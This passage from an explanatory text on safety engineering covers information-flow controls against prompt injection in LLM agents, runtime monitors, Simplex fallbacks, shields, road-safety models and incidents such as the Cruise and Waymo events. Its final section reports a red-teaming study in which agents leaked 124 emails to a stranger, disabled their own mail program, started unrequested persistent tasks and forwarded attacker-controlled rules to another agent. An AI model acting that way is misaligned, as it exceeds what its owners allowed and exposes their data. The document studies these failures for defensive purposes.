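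AgentDojo's tasks are also short. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer's screen, where plans must allow for whatever might appear. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Usefulness measured on AgentDojo may therefore be a poor predictor of usefulness on longer tasks.

### Labels and side channels

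All these guarantees depend on the labels. Doshi and colleagues point out that assigning labels by hand takes a lot of work and that labels are unreliable when software infers them. Their proposal to make tool suppliers provide labels would help inside a company, which can check its own tools. In an open market, somebody would also have to certify the labels. A cautious designer can treat all unlabelled data as private and untrusted, but the agent will then refuse more legitimate work.

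Labels that start out correct can become wrong as a program runs. Suppose a variable starts as "no", with a public label, and the program changes it to "yes" only if a secret bank balance exceeds some limit. Otherwise, the variable keeps its value and its public label, so anyone who knows the program and reads "no" learns that the balance doesn't exceed the limit. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses flows of this kind. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, has the same gap because it uses the same interpreter.

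Garby and colleagues respond with a small programming language for agents and a machine-checked proof that its labels track every such flow, even in programs the model writes itself. The proof does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. The tools' developers must still label the original data correctly and check labels before every sensitive action.

FIDES deliberately offers a weaker guarantee. It tracks data that moves directly into a message but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent emails an accountant only when the user's balance is low, the email's arrival reveals that the balance is low, even if the text never mentions it. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this would mean forbidding almost every visible action once the agent had read anything private. FIDES also doesn't cover side channels such as timing and the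 size of network packets. Dongol describes an agent that is secure against someone who sees only the contents and order of its messages, but not against someone who also sees when each one arrives.

### Approvals

When a policy blocks an action, the system can ask the user to approve it instead of stopping. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions. Dongol shows that if a user approves the use of a tool rather than a particular message, injected instructions can use up the approval on a different message. Approving the exact contents prevents this, but the user then has to read them.

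Labels can reduce the number of questions, since the system needs to ask only about actions it cannot show to be safe. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a successor to FIDES whose planner has access to the policies and tries to avoid violating them. On AgentDojo, this reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. The planner can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can confirm once that the email is trustworthy instead of approving ten separate actions.

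A careless confirmation then does more damage, because it allows all ten actions. The study did not measure how often users would confirm carelessly, since no people took part. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval in successful runs without attacks, and assumed that the user would have said yes.

### Tasks that need the forbidden flow

Garby and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The account number has to pass from an untrusted page to a payment, which the policy forbids. Better planning cannot help, because every plan that completes the task contains that flow. Similarly, many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

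Their own agent, Randori, handles such tasks through endorsement, an explicit step in the plan that marks a specific piece of untrusted data as trusted. The model must write this step before it reads any outside data, so nothing in that data can cause it to add an endorsement. An auditor can also find every endorsement in the program. With one model, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs with endorsement and 62.5% without it.

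Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs against Randori with endorsement. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels correctly recorded that the instructions came from the file, but the plan had endorsed them.

Endorsement has the same limitation as Rushby's sanitizer. The system can prove that untrusted data reaches a payment only through an endorsement, but not that the endorsed data is trustworthy. Designers can make endorsement stricter by accepting only accounts the user has paid before, or only amounts below a limit. These rules check the payment itself, regardless of where the instruction came from, so they still work when the label is wrong.

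## Enforcing constraints while the system runs

CaMeL's interpreter checks a tool call before carrying it out, and the brake controller compares every request with its limit of 5 m/s². Both enforce a constraint without predicting what a language model or planner will do. How much an enforcer can do this way depends on what it can observe and what it can prevent.

### Watching and stopping

The simplest enforcer watches a program step by step and stops it just before a forbidden step. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The reason lies in three limits on the monitor:

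- It observes a single trace, so it cannot enforce a hyperproperty such as secrecy, which depends on what the program might have done in other runs.
- It does not know the future. If the trace so far is unacceptable, the monitor has to stop the program even if a later step would put things right, because the program might halt before reaching that step.
- It has to reject a bad trace after a finite number of steps.

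Any property that a monitor can enforce within these limits is a safety property, because every violation happens at a definite point and nothing the system does afterward can undo it. "The agent eventually notifies Bob" is not a safety property. If the monitor stops the agent for not having notified Bob yet, the agent can no longer do so. If the monitor waits, it can never establish a violation, because the agent could still notify Bob later.

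A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. "The brakes act within 0.5 s of a report" is a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the planner cannot enforce it. If it halts the planner after 0.4 s, the deadline still passes 0.1 s later. Schneider gives the example of a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a shared resource. If the limit counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by preventing the next step.

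A monitor that can delay actions as well as stop them can enforce more constraints than one that can only stop them. It could hold back a calendar update until the agent has written the email to Bob, and then carry out both. This ensures that an email follows every update that takes effect, a property that is not a safety property if the email has no deadline. The monitor still cannot make the agent write the email.

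### Rules for an agent's tool calls

Schneider represents these monitors as automata, simple machines that move between states as the program runs. One of his examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state where the program may do either. The first time the program reads a file, the automaton moves to a second state where sending is not permitted, and it stops the program if the program tries to send. A rule engine for an agent can work the same way, with tool calls in place of the program's reads and sends.

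Tool calls are a convenient place for such checks. Schneider notes that checking every machine instruction could add a lot of overhead, whereas checking a program's requests to the operating system adds little because the program hands over control at those points anyway. An agent likewise hands over control whenever it calls a tool.

Defining the forbidden step is harder. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule works only if its definition of "send" includes them all. An agent without an email tool might still write to a shared document or put private text into a web address it requests. Partitioning must also prevent the agent from changing the monitor's memory.

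In the tests on AgentDojo, policy checks of this kind stopped nearly all attacks but left many ordinary tasks unfinished. Some decisions also require judgement that can't be reduced to a simple rule. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for changes that AI agents want to make to cloud infrastructure. The gate enforces the procedure for admitting a change, but it recognises a mistaken change only with some probability.

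Monitors that only stop a program are easy to combine. Schneider shows that two of them running together enforce both rules, since stopping the program satisfies either one. But together they may prevent the agent from doing any useful work, as with the calendar agent's contradictory rules. Stopping the planner of a moving vehicle is also not enough to make the vehicle safe.

### A trusted fallback

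Runtime assurance gives the monitor something to switch to. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test complex new controllers safely on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

- **Untrusted controller:** it does the normal work, and nobody has proved that it is safe. In the automated vehicle, this is the planner.
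- **Trusted fallback:** it is simple enough for engineers to verify. In the vehicle, it applies the brakes at 5 m/s² until the vehicle stops.
- **Monitor:** it decides which of the two controls the vehicle.

The monitor must check whether the fallback can still keep the vehicle within the rules, not just whether the vehicle has already broken one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, but no controller can now prevent the crash. The paper therefore defines a smaller safe set S, made up of states from which the fallback can keep the system within the rules forever. For the car, S contains the states in which the wall is at least one stopping distance away.

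*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula. The monitor predicts what state the system would be in at the next check if the monitor passed on the planner's command. If that state is in S, the monitor passes on the command. Otherwise, it sends the fallback's command.

We can prove by induction that the vehicle stays in S. It starts in S, and at each check either the planner's command leaves it there or the fallback takes over and keeps it there. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat the proof when they replace the planner, because it does not depend on how the planner works. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating a controller's capability from its authority.

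Some aircraft use a version in which the monitor simply shuts down the component it watches. Rushby explains that this turns a malfunction into a loss of function. The aircraft's other layers of protection can usually handle a component that has stopped working better than one that is malfunctioning.

### When the monitor must brake

The vehicle needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, but a monitor that waits until the obstacle is 50 m away will brake too late. Suppose it checks the distance and speed every 0.1 s, and the planner can accelerate by up to 2 m/s² between checks. If the monitor does nothing now, the worst case is:

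- Distance covered before the next check: 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m
- Speed at the next check: 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s
- Distance covered during the 0.5 s reaction time, at constant speed: 20.2 × 0.5 = 10.1 m
- Distance covered while braking: 20.2² / (2 × 5) = 40.8 m
- Total: 52.9 m

The monitor must therefore act when the obstacle is 52.9 m away. If the threshold were 50 m, the monitor would not act on a check at 50.5 m. By the next check, the obstacle could be 48.5 m away and the vehicle would need 50.9 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

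The detector's 60 m range still leaves 7 m to spare, but the extra distance reduces the top speed at which a report at 60 m is early enough, from 22.1 to 21.5 m/s. Checking more often would recover some of that speed.

Designers also have to decide when the planner gets control back. If the monitor returns control as soon as the danger passes, the planner may accelerate and trigger the brakes again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such abrupt changes can wear out parts and alarm passengers. Frequent switching can also make a system unstable, as with the two steering controllers that doubled the error by alternating. Designers can instead keep the fallback in charge until a separate condition is met, such as the vehicle having stopped.

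The stopping formula describes the safe set exactly, but few machines are this simple. For more complicated ones, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state and check that it leads to a known safe state. Hobbs and colleagues note that a longer simulation is more vulnerable to errors in the measurements. Another method, reachability analysis, calculates every state the machine might reach. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computing, and that the estimated range of states can grow at each step until it is much larger than the true range.

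### Shields

Simplex takes control away from the planner altogether, whereas a shield blocks or corrects individual actions. Researchers developed shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A program learning to drive this way would normally have to crash before it learned to avoid crashing.

To build a shield, engineers write the constraint in temporal logic and use a simplified model of the system to work out which actions are safe in each state. Suppose a vehicle's planner is learning to choose between accelerating at 2 m/s², holding its speed and braking. If the vehicle holds its speed at 20 m/s, it travels 2 m before the next check and then needs 50 m to brake to a stop, or 52 m in total.

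| Distance to obstacle | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 m | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 52.5 m | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| 51 m | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

The planner can try anything the shield allows, so it can learn without hitting the obstacle. This holds only if the shield's model is right. A shield that assumes dry roads would allow fatal actions on wet ones. The planner may also learn to drive at the limit and rely on the shield to brake, which would make the planner dangerous without the shield. Hobbs and colleagues stress that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

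In their 2026 research agenda, Zheng and colleagues suggest using a shield to block individual bad actions and switching to the fallback when the assumptions behind the main controller no longer hold. If fog rolls in, for example, blocking one action at a time may not be enough.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits the planner more gradually. It is a function h(x) of the system's state x that is at least zero in the safe set and negative outside it. For the vehicle, let d be the distance to the obstacle and v the speed. Leaving out the reaction time for now, we can use

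h = d − v²/10,

which is the distance that would remain after the vehicle had braked to a stop. If the vehicle's acceleration is a, the rate of change of h is

dh/dt = −v − va/5.

Nagumo's theorem, which Hobbs and colleagues use, implies that the vehicle stays in the safe set if dh/dt ≥ 0 whenever h = 0, provided the functions are smooth enough. At the boundary h = 0, this condition becomes a ≤ −5, so the vehicle must brake as hard as its specification allows.

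Nagumo's condition restricts the vehicle only at the last moment. A control barrier function applies a condition everywhere in the safe set:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designers choose. The vehicle may use up its margin, but only at a rate proportional to what is left. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes a ≤ 5(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s, it gives these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
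|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² |

At each moment, a program chooses the permitted acceleration closest to the one the planner requested. If the planner requests a constant speed, the program leaves the request unchanged until 60 m, when the vehicle starts to slow gently. To allow for the 0.5 s reaction time, the program has to apply the condition to the state it predicts 0.5 s ahead. Otherwise, the vehicle would travel 10 m before each correction took effect.

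Researchers disagree about how smooth the resulting commands are. Hobbs and colleagues write that this approach eliminates the rapid switching, or chatter, that Simplex can cause, but requires more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists chattering as a problem of barrier functions. The paper recommends Simplex where computing power is limited and decisions are urgent, although it also proposes its own Simplex design. Both may be right, since a formula that is smooth in theory can still produce jerky commands when a computer applies it at intervals to noisy measurements.

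### Enforcers that conflict

Suppose the manufacturer adds a second enforcer that caps braking at 3 m/s² to protect standing passengers. At 20 m/s the vehicle then needs 76.7 m to stop, as it did on the wet road, but the detector reports the obstacle at 60 m. After the reaction time, 50 m remain, so the first rule requires braking at 20² / (2 × 50) = 4 m/s² or more. This exceeds the second rule's limit, so no action satisfies both rules, though the vehicle could satisfy either one alone.

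The conflict also arises if the detector has a longer range. Suppose it reports the obstacle at 77 m and the planner keeps the vehicle's speed constant. The collision monitor does not intervene, since it does not need to act until 52.9 m, and neither does the braking cap, because the vehicle is not braking. At the next check the obstacle is 75 m away, and the vehicle can no longer satisfy both rules. A test that checks only whether some action currently satisfies both rules would pass at 77 m, so it would not prevent the conflict.

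Designers therefore have to test whether the rules can all be obeyed indefinitely. One method is to combine them into a single constraint and find the largest set of states from which some controller can obey it forever. Hobbs and colleagues call this set the viability kernel. The rules are incompatible everywhere if the kernel is empty, and incompatible in practice if it excludes states that the vehicle will meet in normal use. With both braking rules, a vehicle at 20 m/s is in the kernel only if the obstacle is at least 76.7 m away.

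For a machine with two or three variables, engineers can compute the kernel on a grid of states by solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations. When the equations of motion are polynomials, sum-of-squares optimisation can find a safe set automatically, but it takes a moderate to large amount of computation. The set may also be smaller than the true kernel, so a state outside it may still be safe. Engineers can also sample states and simulate them. This can find a conflict quickly, but finding none does not prove that the rules are compatible.

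When designers find a conflict, they can change the conditions or rank the rules. Limiting the vehicle to 17.5 m/s makes both braking rules achievable with the 60 m detector. If the vehicle must go faster, the designers have to decide in advance whether it will exceed the braking cap or hit the obstacle.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance since 2014 to prevent F-16s from flying into the ground. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) treats the pilot as the untrusted controller. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover now, and compares it with a terrain map. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

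Hobbs, who works for the Air Force, and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, ordered the student three times to recover. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

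This is strong evidence that the system can work in a real emergency, since the pilot was unconscious and could not have pulled up. One case does not show how often it succeeds, but Hobbs and colleagues put its reliability at 98% and report that knowing this figure increased test pilots' trust in it.

The developers gave preventing collisions only third place among their requirements:

1. Do no harm.
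2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

The ranking settles conflicts like the one between the braking rules. Because of this ranking, the system deliberately leaves some dangerous situations to the pilot. For example, it does not act during landings or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly to pull up safely.

The second requirement ranks so high because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to do this. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded from the results that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 s to spare. An enforcer that acts earlier has a larger margin for error in each dive, but it may protect fewer pilots overall because more of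 them would switch it off.

### The Cruise accident

A fallback can also cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her, and then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over out of traffic and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month to change how they respond after a crash.

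Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, since a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard to others. In this case, the taxi was already safer where it had stopped, and pulling over took it out of that safer state. The fallback was safe only if nobody was under or touching the vehicle, and the software that should have checked this had misread the crash.

A Simplex proof might not have exposed the problem, because it covers only the constraints and variables that the designers included. If the state consists only of the vehicle's speed and its distance to the obstacle ahead, the proof does not account for a person under the vehicle. Designers therefore need to do a hazard analysis of the fallback as well as the main controller, and ask when each of the fallback's commands would be unsafe.

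### Monitors that share the controller's mistakes

The calculation for the vehicle's monitor assumes that the monitor has the obstacle's position. If the monitor uses the same detector as the planner, and the detector misses the obstacle until it is 35 m away, neither reacts before then. Even if the monitor then brakes at once, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists other things a monitor might share with the controller it checks, including power, processors, communication links and memory. A failure in any of these could disable both at once.

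The same problem affects monitors that check whether the vehicle is in suitable conditions. A vehicle that may drive only in clear weather needs to detect fog. The National Academies point out that a fog detector that relies on a learned component will make errors too. They add that a detector of unfamiliar objects can miss an object that differs from familiar ones in a way that did not vary in the training data.

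Engineers can give the monitor its own, simpler way of sensing. In Perception Simplex, a laser scanner measures the shape of the scene, and a conventional program looks for anything that sticks up from the road, without needing to recognise what it is. Its developers proved that the program detects an object at distance x if the object's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the program's settings. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.1 m, the program would be certain to detect a 0.7 m obstacle up to 60 m away, but a 0.5 m obstacle only up to 40 m away. To guarantee a stop before the lower obstacle, the vehicle could drive at no more than about 17 m/s.

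Such a simple monitor also brakes for harmless objects, such as a car parked in the next lane. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the monitor use the lane markings found by the neural network it watches. If an obstacle is in the next lane, the vehicle only releases the throttle. They tested this in a driving simulator by making the network miss a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each system and position:

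| System | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane markings | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Lane information clearly made the monitor less intrusive. The tests assumed working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lane markings, so they do not show what happens when the lane information is wrong.

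Bansal and colleagues addressed that case with a proof. They modelled the system as a graph of functions, in which errors can pass from one function to the next. If the monitor uses the output of a function that also feeds the obstacle detector, it loses its guarantee, because one error can then affect both. If it uses a function with no path to or from the obstacle detector, as they consider lane detection to be, it still protects against errors in the obstacle detector alone.

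If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, however, borrowing the lane markings increases the risk, because the monitor might judge that an obstacle straight ahead is in the next lane and fail to brake. Suppose each error has a 50% chance of passing along each connection. By the paper's formulas, the chance of an unsafe result is 75% for the network alone, 50% with Perception Simplex, and 62.5% when Perception Simplex borrows the lane markings.

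Bansal and colleagues consider this double failure outside the guarantee of either design. But in their tests, one neural network produced both outputs from the same camera and laser data. Glare that hides an obstacle could also hide the lane markings. Two functions can fail from a shared cause even when there is no path between them, so designers would need separate evidence that the two rarely fail together.

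Auto GCAS checks that its components are still sending signals and that the values are plausible, and it does not start a recovery if a supporting system has failed. If the navigation system gave the wrong orientation, a recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Withholding the recovery is acceptable because a pilot is normally flying the aircraft. In a driverless vehicle, switching off the monitor would leave only the unchecked planner in control.

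### Systems that cannot simply stop

Stopping is a convenient fallback because a stationary vehicle can remain stationary indefinitely. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback might be to fly in a circle clear of terrain and other aircraft. A spacecraft near another one can enter an orbit that keeps a safe distance without further use of its engines. In both cases, the monitor has to check that the craft can still reach the circle or orbit, just as the vehicle's monitor checks that the vehicle can still stop.

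These fallbacks have limits. An aeroplane can circle only until it runs low on fuel, so its designers also need a plan for landing. A small disturbance can push a spacecraft out of a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a fallback controller that steers the spacecraft back towards the safe states, or a larger safe set that leaves room for disturbances.

Software agents can usually pause, but a pause can leave a task half finished. If an agent is moving a company's website to a new server and has already shut down the old one, stopping the agent keeps the website offline. A monitor that checks one call at a time might approve the shutdown and then block the next step. Designers can avoid this by having the agent submit the whole sequence for approval before it starts, or by ordering the steps so that it can safely stop after any of them. With the second approach, the agent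 would start and test the new server before shutting down the old one.

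## Systems whose parts have different owners

The contracts, partitions and monitors described so far need a designer who can choose the parts, or at least reject one that does not fit. Nobody has that power over a public road, where an automated car drives among human drivers and other companies' cars, whose software its manufacturer cannot inspect. Agents that exchange messages with other people's agents are in the same position.

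The manufacturer cannot test every combination either. With 30 versions of driving software on the road, there are 435 possible pairs and more than a billion groups, and every update adds more. When a test reveals a conflict, the manufacturer may be unable to fix it alone, as when Uber needed Volvo's help to settle which braking system had priority. But the manufacturer can decide what to assume about how other road users behave, and design its cars to be safe if those assumptions hold.

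### The gap to the car in front

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of such assumptions, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is based on the legal duty to take reasonable care. A driver who allowed for everything that others might do could never drive, so RSS requires drivers to allow only for what others might reasonably do.

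Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model for self-driving cars, has five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way if others fail to give it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The first rule requires a minimum following distance.

Let vᵣ be the rear car's speed and v_f the front car's speed. The front car suddenly brakes at a rate of at most B. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b.

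1. While responding, the rear car travels vᵣρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of vᵣ + aρ.
2. It then needs (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b to stop.
3. The front car travels v_f² / 2B before it stops.

The gap has to cover the difference:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This is enough to rule out an earlier collision, because the gap between them is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped. The model assumes that b is smaller than B, so after the cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

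Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car responds in 0.5 s, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 5 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s².

- Rear car while responding: 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m
- Rear car while braking, from 21 m/s: 21² / (2 × 5) = 44.1 m
- Front car while braking: 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m
- Minimum distance: 10.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 m

The rear car covers this distance in about 1.5 s. If the front car were a stationary obstacle, the formula would give 54.35 m, still within the detector's 60 m range. The required distance is more than the 50 m in the original stopping calculation because the rear car may now speed up before it brakes.

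### If everyone complies

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that there would be no accidents if all road users followed RSS, a result they call "utopia". For cars in a single lane that never reverse, the proof is short. Before a rear car can hit the car in front, the gap must become too small. At that moment the rear car begins its response, and the formula ensures that it still has enough room. Either the gap becomes safe again, or the rear car stops and may not set off until the gap is safe. The same reasoning applies the next time, so no collision happens. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this part of RSS with a machine-checked proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the claim to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians.

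RSS also solves part of the problem of unknown combinations. A car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for each nearby car and obeys the lowest. This satisfies every limit, because accelerating less to meet one limit never breaks another, however many cars there are and whoever built them.

This depends on how the rules are written. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a small change that would also require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. A car between a braking car and a speeding one would then have to brake and accelerate at once, like the vehicle whose two protective functions sent the brakes conflicting commands. The simple proof would no longer work, and designers would have to analyse all the cars together.

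### If someone does not

One driver who breaks the rules can remove the guarantee for others. Suppose the front car runs into a broken-down lorry and stops almost instantly. The driver behind followed RSS and kept the required 29.35 m, but in the worst case still hits the front car at about 16 m/s, and passengers get hurt.

A careful car also cannot always avoid being hit, because on a motorway with several lanes other cars may surround it and leave it no way to escape. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore promise only that a car following RSS will never cause an accident. This promise may help settle who is liable, but it is weaker than a promise that no loss will occur.

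The calculation also assumes that the rear car's measurements are correct. If it measures the front car's speed as 20 m/s when the true speed is 18 m/s, it will calculate that the front car needs 25 m to stop, but the front car can stop in 20.25 m. The safe distance at the front car's true speed is 34.1 m, so a rear car that keeps 29.35 m is nearly 5 m too close.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, by having at least two independent subsystems detect each object. They aim for no more than one fatality in a billion hours of driving, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to validate the sensing. This estimate depends on the subsystems failing independently. If they do, and each of two subsystems fails in one hour out of 30,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But fog or glare can affect both at once, which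 would make them fail together more often.

### Choosing the numbers

The value assumed for the front car's hardest braking, B, is a matter of judgement, because the rear car cannot measure it in advance. The table shows how this value affects the gap at 20 m/s and the number of 5-metre-long cars that can pass along a lane in an hour.

| Assumed braking of the front car | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
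|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21.0 m | 2,770 |
| 8 m/s² | 29.35 m | 2,100 |
| 10 m/s² | 34.35 m | 1,830 |
| Stops instantly | 54.35 m | 1,210 |

A manufacturer has a commercial reason to choose a low value, since customers may dislike a car that leaves large gaps that others can cut into. Technical analysis alone also can't determine the right value. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

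If manufacturers choose different values for the safety rules, their cars can collide even when each car follows its own manufacturer's version. Suppose one company assumes that other cars brake at no more than 6 m/s², and its car keeps a gap of 21 m. Another company's car brakes in front of it at 8 m/s², which that company considers reasonable. In the worst case, the first car hits the second at about 9 m/s. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

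The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, partly addresses this problem. Intel, which owned Mobileye, offered RSS as a starting point for it. The standard specifies which assumptions about other road users a safety model must include, such as how hard they may brake and how long they take to respond. It does not fix the values or require manufacturers to use RSS. One company can therefore choose 6 m/s² and another 8 m/s² while both follow IEEE 2846, although the standard makes it easier for a regulator to find the difference.

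### The San Francisco power cut

RSS prevents collisions, but cars can still block a city's streets without colliding. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A car may also request confirmation before it crosses.

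According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that they created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing and others stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

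For a single car, asking before crossing is sensible and takes a few seconds. The trouble came from many cars asking at once. To use invented numbers, suppose Waymo could answer ten requests a minute and normally received two. Almost every car would get an immediate answer. If a power cut raised the number to 15 a minute, the queue would grow by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars would be waiting, and the next car to ask would wait ten minutes. The queue at any service with a fixed capacity grows like this when requests arrive faster than it can answer them. Cars that wait in the road also slow the traffic around them.

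Tests of one car at one dark signal could not have revealed the backlog. Small power cuts had not revealed it either. Waymo says the confirmation requests, which it introduced when it had fewer cars, had worked well during those cuts.

As the power cut continued, Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but a car that has misjudged an intersection is also less likely to be checked.

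Waymo, which had an interest in how people saw the event, blames the congestion mainly on the scale of the power cut. Its account omits how many cars stopped and how long they waited, so outsiders cannot work out how much its cars contributed. Because Waymo owned the whole fleet, it could at least park all the cars. If ten companies had each run a tenth of the fleet, each might have seen only a short queue of its own cars, and none could have cleared the streets alone.

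### Two weeks with six agents

Software agents with different owners can also share a space. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks while 20 AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, memory that lasted between conversations, and unrestricted command-line access. The agents also used Discord, a messaging service, to communicate with their owners, other people and each other. They ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools and messages.

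Four agents used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server, while the other two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. The conversations between agents that the study describes in detail therefore each involved only one model, and the study offers little evidence about how models from different providers affect each other.

The study showed that even a single agent has parts with different owners. When a researcher asked one of the Kimi agents about the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, the reply broke off with an "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues attribute the error to Moonshot AI's service. The agent's owner had no way to fix it.

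Shapira and colleagues describe 11 cases and five attempts that did not go as the researchers had expected. Most of the failures needed only one agent. One agent, for example, gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. The same agent also disabled its own email program to protect a secret, although the secret was still in the mailbox. A few failures did need a second agent:

- **A conversation without an end.** A researcher asked two agents to keep replying to each other. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They also began a project that nobody had requested, and one set up a permanent background task to check for messages from the other.
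- **Mistaken identity.** In a shared channel, an agent treated its own earlier messages as coming from a second copy of itself. It posted its source code publicly to compare the two. The confusion lasted about six minutes.
- **The spread of bad rules.** An outsider had gained control of a document whose rules one agent was following. That agent sent the document to another agent without being asked.
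- **Agreement without independent evidence.** Two agents received a message claiming that someone had taken over their owner's Discord account. They rightly rejected it, but both checked by asking the same Discord account. If the claim had been true, both would have been wrong.

In the last case, two pieces of software can fail for the same reason, as two sensors can in the same fog, so a second check is useful only if it relies on different evidence.

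Contact between agents also helped. One agent refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another agreed to it. When the two discussed the requests, the first warned the second that they looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and the second adopted a stricter policy. Cutting off all contact between agents would prevent such warnings.

These cases show that the failures can happen, but not how often they do. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate rates and did not record every unsuccessful attempt. The software was an early version, and its scheduled tasks often failed to run. People started most of the agents' actions. The endless conversation used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, but thousands of such pairs could use millions.

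### Which group risks people have observed

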